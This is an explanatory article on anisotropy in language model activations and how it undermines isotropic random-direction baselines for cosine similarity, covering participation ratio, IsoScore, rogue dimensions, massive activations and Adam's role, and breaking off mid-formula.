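# Anisotropy of language model activations and the choice of random baselines

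## What does a random-direction baseline assume about activations?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each stage of its computation, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Interpretability research, which studies what these networks compute, relies heavily on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Researchers have proposed directions for single words, for personas, and for a model's tendency to acknowledge a hint it was given. Two arbitrary vectors usually have some similarity by chance, so a proposed direction needs a baseline for comparison. The usual baseline is a set of random directions, drawn so that every direction is equally likely. Real activations point in some directions more than others, a property called anisotropy, which affects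 how much similarity to expect by chance.

### Activations, directions and angles

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running vector and adds something to it. That running vector is the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the update as

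xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector that enters layer i and cᵢ is the layer's contribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model they mostly study, these vectors have 4,096 coordinates. One activation is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the activations over a body of text form a cloud of points. It is equally an arrow from the origin to that point, and angles between activations are angles between arrows.

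A direction is a vector considered without its length. Researchers usually get one by subtracting one average activation from another, which gives a difference-of-means direction. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) finds the direction for a word by giving the model the prompt "Here is a word:" followed by that word, averaging the activations over the word's tokens, subtracting the same average over 99 baseline words, and scaling the result to length 1. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) average the activations over responses that acknowledge a planted hint and subtract the average over responses that do not. Steering means adding a direction back into the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

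To compare two directions one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for ones that point in opposite directions. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the cosine.

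A related quantity is the projection, the part of a vector that lies along a direction. For a direction n of length 1, the projection of v is (v · n)n, and removing it leaves v − (v · n)n. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use this subtraction in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* to weaken a search model's preference for machine-written passages. A vector can also be projected onto a subspace, the set of all combinations of some k directions. This projection is the sum of the vector's projections onto k perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Its squared length divided by the squared length of the vector is the share of the vector that lies inside the subspace. For a single direction, that share is the squared cosine.

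### Two concept directions with a cosine of 0.2

Suppose a researcher builds directions for two concepts in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, finds that their cosine is 0.2, and wants to know whether that is more than chance. The angle between the directions is about 78 degrees, and only 4% of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

Answering the question requires specifying what chance would produce. A null distribution gives the values that a statistic would take, and their probabilities, if the claimed structure were absent. It has to be a distribution because unrelated vectors are almost never exactly perpendicular. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the null for random directions in a model's parameter space as "a distribution rather than a point", centred on zero with a spread that depends only on the number of dimensions.

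A random-direction baseline usually assumes that both vectors come from an isotropic Gaussian, meaning that every coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. Patrawala and colleagues give a short derivation of what this implies for the cosine between the vectors.

Scale both vectors to length 1, so that the cosine is just the sum of the products uⱼvⱼ over the d coordinates. Each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so every product averages zero, and so does the cosine. For the variance, square the sum. The cross terms, which multiply different coordinates together, again average zero by symmetry. What survives is the sum of uⱼ²vⱼ². The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each averages 1/d. The two vectors are independent, hence uⱼ²vⱼ² averages 1/d × 1/d. There are d such terms,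 and the total is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.0156

and a cosine of 0.2 sits 12.8 standard deviations from zero.

The full distribution of the angle between random directions is also known. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces the normal limit for this angle back to the mathematician Émile Borel. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) give the exact density of the angle θ in p dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(p−2). They find that after rescaling it is already very close to a normal curve at p = 5. Under the exact density, the probability of a cosine beyond ±0.2 in 4,096 dimensions is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸.

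Under this baseline, searching for a striking pair would not explain a cosine of 0.2 either. Cai and colleagues also derive how the smallest angle among many random vectors behaves. For 1,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which make 499,500 pairs, their result puts the largest cosine typically at around 0.07, far below 0.2.

### How researchers use the yardstick

Recent papers use this calculation with small variations. Patrawala and colleagues find that adjacent layers of several models write partly opposing vectors into the residual stream, and they note that a cosine of −0.1 is a six-sigma event under the isotropic null. Nguyen and colleagues compare steering vectors for four kinds of hint. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four align, with cosines from 0.49 to 0.82. They give the standard deviation expected by chance as 0.016 to 0.020 for models of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, and add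 that any cosine above 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations. This is correct at 4,096 dimensions, but a cosine of 0.05 is only about two and a half standard deviations at 2,560.

Huang and colleagues test whether the direction from human-written to machine-written passages resembles the direction from irrelevant to relevant ones. Their embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole passage) have 768 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036. The cosines they measure exceed three standard deviations (0.108). They call the random-vector baseline an idealized reference because the embeddings can be anisotropic, and they add a second check that preserves the observed geometry.

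A random-direction baseline can also support a claim that two directions are unrelated. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) uses one to compare the weight vectors of probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations. It samples random vectors in roughly 8,000 dimensions, finds that 99.9% of their cosines lie within ±0.036, and treats probe weights whose cosines fall in that range as effectively uncorrelated. This interpretation assumes that the cosines of unrelated vectors are centred at zero. If unrelated vectors in that space normally had a cosine of 0.3, a value near zero would need explaining.

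A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average 1/4096 of its squared length along any fixed direction, and k/4096 inside any fixed k-dimensional subspace. The 4% overlap in the running case is about 164 times the average for a single direction. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) simulates small random subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions and gets an average angle of 88.7 degrees between them, so it treats angles near that value as close to orthogonal.

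*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how strongly a model's state just before a prediction projects onto a direction for plain word frequency. This projection shrinks as models grow, but larger models have more dimensions, so projections onto random directions shrink too. The study therefore repeats the measurement with 200 random unit vectors per model. The frequency projection is well above the random ones from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and close to them at 405 billion. The isotropic null is useful here because it separates a change in the model from an effect of having more dimensions.

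### What the calculation takes for granted

The derivation relied on the symmetry of the Gaussian. Its zero mean made the products cancel, and its equal variance in every direction made each squared coordinate average 1/d. The derivation also assumed that the two vectors were drawn independently, so the procedure that produced them could not have pushed them together or apart.

This last assumption is easy to overlook because it concerns the researcher's method and would matter even in a perfectly isotropic space. Take the recipe that subtracts an average over baseline words. Suppose the words' activations really are independent isotropic draws, with no relation among any of them. Two concept vectors, a − m and b − m, still share the baseline average m. If m averages k words, the expected dot product of the two vectors is 1/k of a typical squared length, while each vector's own squared length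 is 1 + 1/k of it. In a high-dimensional space their cosine then lands close to

(1/k) / (1 + 1/k) = 1/(k + 1)

With 99 baseline words, as in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, this comes to 0.01, which is less than one standard deviation and harmless. With four baseline words it comes to 0.2, or 12.8 standard deviations, so a researcher would get the same result as in the running example from unrelated concepts.

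*SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering experiments, describes the isotropic family as preserving "nothing but scale". A random Gaussian vector has not been through the averaging and subtracting that produced the real direction. Independence can also fail because of the model's architecture. Patrawala and colleagues point out that each layer reads a residual stream that already contains the previous layer's output, so the contributions of adjacent layers can hardly be independent.

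A result of 12.8 standard deviations rules out the combination of zero mean, equal variance and independent production, but it doesn't show which of them is false. The researcher therefore can't conclude from this result alone that the two concepts are related. Cai and colleagues list testing for spherical symmetry among the uses of their angle distributions, and in such a test an improbable angle is evidence that the vectors are not spherically symmetric. There is good reason to take this interpretation seriously in real models, because *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds that cosines between the input vectors of different tokens are mostly positive in almost all the models it examines.

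### Off-centre clouds and stretched clouds

A cloud of activations can be anisotropic because of its position or its shape, and these affect cosines differently. Both effects are visible in two dimensions.

To see the effect of position, consider the four points (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and they spread equally around it horizontally and vertically. But the six cosines between their vectors average 0.93, and none is below 0.8. The cosines are high because the points are centered away from the origin, so each vector is the sum of the same large mean vector and a smaller offset. The direction of that mean vector is the common mean direction.

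The covariance matrix, written Σ, describes the shape of the cloud of activations. It has one row and one column per coordinate. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, and each other entry is the covariance of two coordinates, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, illustrates this with a made-up model whose activations have two coordinates and zero mean. The activations form a tilted elliptical cloud, with variances of 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8.

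The eigenvectors of Σ, also called its principal directions, lie along the perpendicular axes of that ellipse, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. For Feucht's matrix the eigenvalues are 3.73 and 0.67, so the long axis carries 85% of the total variance. Because this cloud is centred, an arrow points up the long axis as often as down it, and the average cosine between independent draws is zero. An off-centre cloud would shift the middle of the null distribution. Stretching the cloud widens the distribution, because arrows crowd towards the two ends of the long axis and individual cosines become larger in magnitude. Their root-mean-square is 0.76, compared with 0.71 for a round cloud in two dimensions.

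With thousands of eigenvalues one wants a summary of the stretching, and a common choice is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of Σ. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes, it equals 1 when all the variance lies along one line and d when the variance is the same in every direction. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) treats it as a softer version of counting the nonzero eigenvalues: n equal ones give exactly n, and shrinking one of them gives something between n − 1 and n.

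| Eigenvalues | Sum, squared | Sum of squares | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 12.25 | 3.25 | 3.77 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 169 | 103 | 1.64 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 3.73, 0.67 (Feucht's ellipse) | 19.36 | 14.34 | 1.35 |

The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues because it squares them. If one direction carries half of the total variance, the ratio cannot exceed 4, however many dimensions the space has.

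The participation ratio doesn't depend on where the activations are centred, because the covariance matrix measures spread around the mean. The four points to the right of the origin have a ratio of 2, the highest possible in two dimensions, although their cosines average 0.93. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the mean before computing the ratio, and reports that the mean direction otherwise dominates the eigenvalues. Describing a cloud of activations therefore takes at least two numbers, one for how far it is from the origin and one for how stretched it is. The 4,096 in the running case is only the number of coordinates, and whether 0.2 is more than chance depends on how a real model's activations are distributed across those coordinates.

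## How uneven are the activations of real language models?

Researchers have measured anisotropy in language models since at least 2019, usually by taking the average cosine between the activations of random words. For isotropic activations this average would be zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations* (Ethayarajh, 2019) computed it for each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It was above zero everywhere except in ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters alone. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose to nearly 1 at the last layer, where the activations of two random words point in almost the same direction. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic than lower ones, though BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

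Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's activation depends on its context, which meant comparing the activations of one word across many sentences. An average cosine of 0.95 among them would normally suggest that context hardly matters. But if random words in that layer have an average cosine of 0.99, the occurrences of this one word are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh's correction is a subtraction at each layer:

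adjusted similarity = average cosine for the word − average cosine for random words

In this example it gives −0.04. After the same correction, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 are no more alike than words picked at random. This baseline improves on an isotropic Gaussian because it comes from the model's own activations, but it only moves the centre of the null distribution. To calculate how improbable a cosine of 0.2 is, we also need the distribution's spread.

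### One coordinate can determine the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the similarity back to individual coordinates. They wrote the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate:

cᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th coordinates of the two vectors, and the d terms add up to the cosine. For example, u = (10, 1, −1, 1) and v = (10, −1, 1, 1) both have a squared length of 103, and their dot product is 100 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 99, so their cosine is 0.96. The first coordinate contributes 100/103, or 0.97, and the other three together contribute −0.01. Without the first coordinate, the cosine would be −0.33.

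A large coordinate can affect cosines in two ways. If the first coordinate is 10 for every token, it adds nearly the same amount to every cosine, and the differences between pairs still come from the other coordinates. If it is 10 for half of the tokens and −10 for the rest, every cosine is close to 1 or −1, depending on whether the signs match. The cosines then average about zero over many pairs, even though this coordinate determines each one. Averaging the contributions therefore detects only the constant kind of coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel ran a separate test for the variable kind.

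For the averages they used 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. They tested four transformers with 768 coordinates each, and also Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give every word a single fixed vector. These are their results for the most anisotropic layer of each transformer:

| Model | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
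|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

The second test measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain after the top ones were removed. With one coordinate removed, the rest explained 2.8% of the variance in XLNet's final layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed but only 23% with three removed. In the input layers of these three models, removing three coordinates made almost no difference.

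Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. These coordinates have means far from zero and unusually large variances. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08. The study concludes that the anisotropy of these models comes from one to five coordinates rather than the whole space. It also finds that standardising every coordinate makes cosine similarities informative again.

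### Position and shape need separate measures

The average cosine reflects the position of a cloud and hardly reacts to its shape. To see why this holds in any number of dimensions, scale every activation to length 1. A random pair consists of two independent draws, so the average of their dot products equals the dot product of their averages:

average cosine = ‖average of the unit vectors‖²

The average cosine of Feucht's centred ellipse was zero because its unit vectors cancel out. In *IsoScore* (2021), Rudman, Gillman and colleagues moved the mean of a round, ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud away from the origin, and the average cosine approached 1. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) cites this result when discussing Ethayarajh's conclusion that activations form a "narrow cone".

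Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of isotropy. Rudman and colleagues define it as equal variance in all directions, so a round cloud of activations far from the origin counts as isotropic. Under the broader definition, which also requires a zero mean, it is anisotropic.

IsoScore, the measure that Rudman and colleagues propose, depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It runs from 0, when all the variance lies along one line, to 1, when every direction has the same variance. The calculation scales the list of n eigenvalues to length √n and takes its distance from a list of n ones. The squared distance is 2n − 2√(n · PR), where PR is the participation ratio, because the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the length of their list is √PR. Dividing by 2(n − √n), the largest value possible, gives what they call the squared isotropy defect, δ². Their next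 step computes n − δ²(n − √n), which works out to √(n · PR), and squares it. After the final rescaling, the whole procedure reduces to

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1)

IsoScore and the participation ratio carry the same information, so published values of one can be converted to the other. Rudman and colleagues report IsoScores below 0.18 for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, which means fewer than 140 effective dimensions out of 768. GPT and GPT-2 have fewer than two. They also find no significant fall in IsoScore from early to late layers, so the trend that Ethayarajh saw in GPT-2 concerns the position of the cloud of activations more than its shape.

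Rudman and colleagues obtained lower average cosines than earlier studies did. A difference in the text or in the choice of tokens is a more likely cause than sampling noise, which they suspect because some of those studies used as few as 1,000 pairs. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs can't exceed about 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel used 500,000 pairs and still found an average cosine of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer.

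Two more recent results confirm that position and shape vary separately. In *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), subtracting a large common component from BERT's token embeddings leaves the estimate of their effective dimension unchanged at 561. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued training nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on African languages, penalizing high average cosines in the final layer in some runs and low IsoScores in others. In Qwen3 8B, the cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.69 and left IsoScore unchanged to three decimals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the IsoScore penalty raised IsoScore by 0.027 and lowered the average cosine by only 0.05, compared with 0.02 under ordinary training.

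Meyer and Buys call the effect of each penalty on the other measure negligible, but a small change in IsoScore can amount to many effective dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates, a rise of 0.027 is about 110 additional dimensions. The cosine penalty changed the IsoScore of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.003, which is still about 12 dimensions, a large change if the participation ratio starts at 20.

### Measurements on current models

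Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report both position and shape for 21 models from five families. Their text consists of the same sentences in ten languages. For position they average the cosine over 5,000 random pairs of activations. For shape they count how many principal directions it takes to cover 98% of the variance. The following values come from the layer at which each model's activations for different languages overlap most:

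| Model | Coordinates | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of coordinates and the same average cosine, but capturing 98% of the variance in their activations takes thousands of directions for OPT-6.7B and only two for Qwen3-8B. The procedure can't return a number below two, so the true number for Qwen3-8B could be one. The contrast also holds at a 90% threshold, where OPT-6.7B needs 2,144 directions and Qwen3-8B still needs two.

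This kind of count can differ greatly from the participation ratio. If one direction out of 4,096 carries half of the variance and the others share the rest equally, covering 98% of the variance takes more than 3,900 directions, but the participation ratio is just under 4. The high count for OPT-6.7B shows that many directions have some variance, but it does not show whether a few of them have far more than the others.

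Even when the count is low, the remaining directions can carry information. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the language of a text from middle-layer activations of BLOOM-7.1B, SmolLM3-3B and the Qwen3 models. Classifiers that used only the top directions did no better than guessing among ten languages, but those that used all the other directions, which have little variance, were right 96 to 99% of the time.

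Participation ratios also vary between model families. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) gives 43 for an OLMo model, 1.5 for a Llama model and 1.0 for a Qwen model, in which one coordinate carries almost all the variance.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examined six models and describes GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next. This figure applies only to input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and not to activations deeper in the model. It is the ratio between the lengths of the mean vectors, which are 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison leaves out SmolLM2-135M, whose mean vector has a length of 2.18. Including that model would lower the ratio to about ten.

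The length of a mean vector depends on the units as well. If a model stored all its embeddings at 100 times the length, the mean would be 100 times longer, but every angle would stay the same. Shravan also reports the average cosines, which don't depend on scale. They are 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.06 for Gemma-3-1B and 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B, the fourth highest of the six models.

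All these figures describe activations or embeddings, but the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream behave differently. Patrawala and colleagues compared the contributions of adjacent layers in Llama at different tokens, which should be unrelated. The average cosine was close to zero, at −0.004. But the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the isotropic value of 0.0156, because a layer's contributions fill only about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. With this standard deviation, the cosine of −0.1 that was a six-sigma event under the isotropic null is a three-sigma event.

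### Differences between layers and languages

Anisotropy varies a lot between layers. In most of the families that Holmström and colleagues measured, the average cosine rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last two. Some layers of OPT and Qwen3 reach 0.99. XGLM-4.5B is an exception, with a dip to 0.57 in the middle of the network. Meyer and Buys find a similar profile in Gemma 3, where the average cosine is high in most layers and falls steeply at the final one. GPT-2, by contrast, was most anisotropic at the end.

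The shape of the cloud also varies with depth. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, and measured the participation ratio across the layers. It drops to roughly ten in the middle layers and rises to 70 or more at the last. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) finds the same dip with a related measure, the effective rank, across 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. In more than 99.7% of them, the effective rank is lowest somewhere between the first and last layers. It then rises by about 53 on average by the final layer. The size of this rise depends on how one normalises the activations, but the dip appears either way. A null distribution from the final layer is therefore a poor baseline for the middle layers, where researchers often look for concept directions.

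Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages and found that those with less training text mostly have higher average cosines. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine is −0.95 in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed the attention in Llama models so that each word could draw on later words as well as earlier ones. This raised the average cosine between random words in every layer.

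### Which tokens enter the sample

Two studies of the same model can also disagree because they sample different tokens. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares only the last-token activations of different prompts. Their average cosine similarity is around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model, and it barely changes with depth. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that compared tokens within a single prompt and found that their similarity in Llama increases with depth. Tokens in one prompt share a context, so some of their similarity comes from that context rather than from a common mean over all text.

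A difference-of-means direction is one average minus another, so whatever the two averages have in common cancels out. The 0.2 in Llama therefore can't be used directly as a baseline for the two concept directions in the running example, even though their cosine is also 0.2.

The first token of a text deserves special attention. Many models put a marker there, the beginning-of-sequence token, and in the middle layers its activation often contains massive activations, which are extreme values in a few fixed coordinates. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one such token is enough to make the activations of a whole text look almost one-dimensional. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share of the total squared length that lies along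 the strongest direction is then at least

M / (M + R)

and more if the other activations partly align with the first. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then M is 10,000 when R is 999, and the share is at least 91%. Subtracting the mean hardly helps, because the long vector moves the mean by only a thousandth of its own length. With 91% of the variance in one direction, the participation ratio can't exceed 1.2, whatever the other 999 tokens look like.

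The first token has little effect on the average cosine. It belongs to only 0.2% of all pairs in this text, so including it can change the average by at most 0.004. This is another reason the two kinds of measure can differ, and the first token may contribute to Qwen's very low dimension counts.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the effect in Llama 3 8B by removing what the feed-forward part of the first layer adds to the beginning-of-sequence token, which stopped that token's activation from growing. The entropy of the activations, which is low when a few directions dominate, normally falls to 0.02 bits in this model, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits after the intervention. They also observed a very long activation for the first token together with low entropy in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters.

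Leaving out such tokens can change published numbers. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025), which studies models trained on protein sequences, includes an erratum correcting an earlier version that had counted the tokens marking the beginning or end of a sequence. Without them, the effective dimensions were higher, but the pattern of expansion and contraction across layers remained.

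Omitting the beginning-of-sequence token from the input doesn't always prevent massive activations. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped this token with the one at position 16 in three models. The moved token still had massive activations, and so did the ordinary word that now came first. For those models it is safer to discard the first position as well as the beginning-of-sequence token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) finds massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input includes the beginning-of-sequence token. In Gemma 3 they also appear without it, but are much smaller.

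## Where does the anisotropy come from, and does the model use it?

Several parts of training produce different kinds of anisotropy. The optimiser, the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes, can push all token embeddings in one direction and can make single coordinates stand out. Massive activations come from a few early layers. Some models depend on the common mean direction in the middle of the network, which has a different origin.

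### Why token embeddings drift together

To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation h with one embedding eᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. It then turns these scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, worked out what one training step does to the embeddings. If t is the correct next token and η is the learning rate, plain gradient descent makes these changes:

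correct token: +η(1 − pₜ)h

every other token: −ηpᵢh

The correct embedding moves towards h and all the others move away from it. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these changes add up to zero, and the average embedding stays where it was. This contradicts earlier work, which attributed the drift of embeddings away from the origin to the shared push away from h.

Adam, the optimiser most language model developers use, upsets this balance. It divides each change by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk find that, for a token's embedding, this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. The embedding of a token that is 100 times as common therefore moves about a tenth as far for the same gradient.

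Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. Gradient descent changes their embeddings by +0.5ηh, −0.3ηh and −0.2ηh, which add up to zero. If the correct token is 100 times as common as the other two, Adam shrinks its change tenfold relative to theirs. The sum is then proportional to 0.05 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.45, and the average embedding moves away from h.

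Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's modification, Coupled Adam, uses the same divisor for every token, namely the average over the vocabulary. They trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect. The shift in the table is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding:

| Parameters, training tokens | Shift, Adam | Shift, Coupled Adam | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
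|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M, 20B | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

If all embeddings had the same length, their average cosine would equal the square of the shift. For the smallest model, this square is 0.67 under Adam and 0.001 under Coupled Adam. Coupled Adam also raised the correlation between the cosines and human ratings of word similarity, from 0.05 to 0.57 in this model and from 0.54 to 0.67 in the largest run.

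Changing one part of the optimiser removed most of the shift, which is strong evidence that Adam causes it. Some shift remained in the larger runs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this is because their models use the same embeddings for input and output, while the derivation covers only output embeddings. They also tried gradient descent with momentum for the embeddings of the smallest model. After 20 billion tokens, the shift was 0.02 and the loss was 3.00, between the losses for Adam and Coupled Adam.

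Token frequency may also help explain why activations are stretched. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked embeddings across training checkpoints of Pythia and SmolLM2 models and found that those of frequent tokens move less (a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency). They argue that this hides the curvature of the space from the model, and that training then amplifies the directions that activations already occupy. In support, they show that training gradients concentrate much more in those directions than in an equal number of control directions. This is consistent with training strengthening directions that are already strong, but it doesn't explain how they first became strong. The frequency pattern is also much weaker in EuroBERT, with correlations of −0.2 and 0.1 in the two models tested.

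### Why single coordinates stand out

In principle, no coordinate of the residual stream should be special. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged. In the Anthropic study *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what breaks this symmetry.

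Their test treats the coordinates of one activation as a sample and computes the sample's kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If concepts lie along random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher. When they randomly rotated the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3.

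Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes:

- **Normalisation.** The standard version, LayerNorm, treats coordinates separately to a small degree. With a version that has no preferred coordinates, the tails were as heavy as before or heavier.
- **Rounding errors.** Rotating the weights of the trained model hardly changed its loss, so its predictions don't depend on how the computer rounds numbers in particular coordinates.
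- **Shared coordinates.** Two further models had fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished.

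This left Adam as the most likely cause, because it scales each parameter's updates separately. Elhage and colleagues called the conclusion provisional, since they hadn't trained a model without Adam. Caples and Neuhaus later trained a 12-million-parameter model with and without it. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100. With gradient descent with momentum, it stayed near zero, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also finds weaker outliers with gradient descent than with Adam.

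Optimisers that do not scale coordinates separately are a practical alternative. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that, in the simpler problem of factoring a matrix, gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo treat all rotations alike, while Adam does not. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) proposes OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's scaling in rotated coordinates. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) report in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without Adam, and that the model did not have the usual outliers.

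These experiments explain why one coordinate can hold so much of the variance, but not why activations are off-centre or stretched. A rotation changes the coordinates but leaves all angles and eigenvalues the same. A model could therefore have a kurtosis of 3, no rogue dimensions and an average cosine of 0.9 if its mean vector were spread over thousands of coordinates. So the absence of outlier coordinates does not justify an isotropic baseline.

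### How massive activations form

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward part of the second layer writes them into the residual stream. Later layers add far smaller values to the same coordinates, so the extreme values persist until the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding nearly the opposite amount.

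The feed-forward part of these models multiplies two linear functions of its input x. In the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

λₖ(s · x)²

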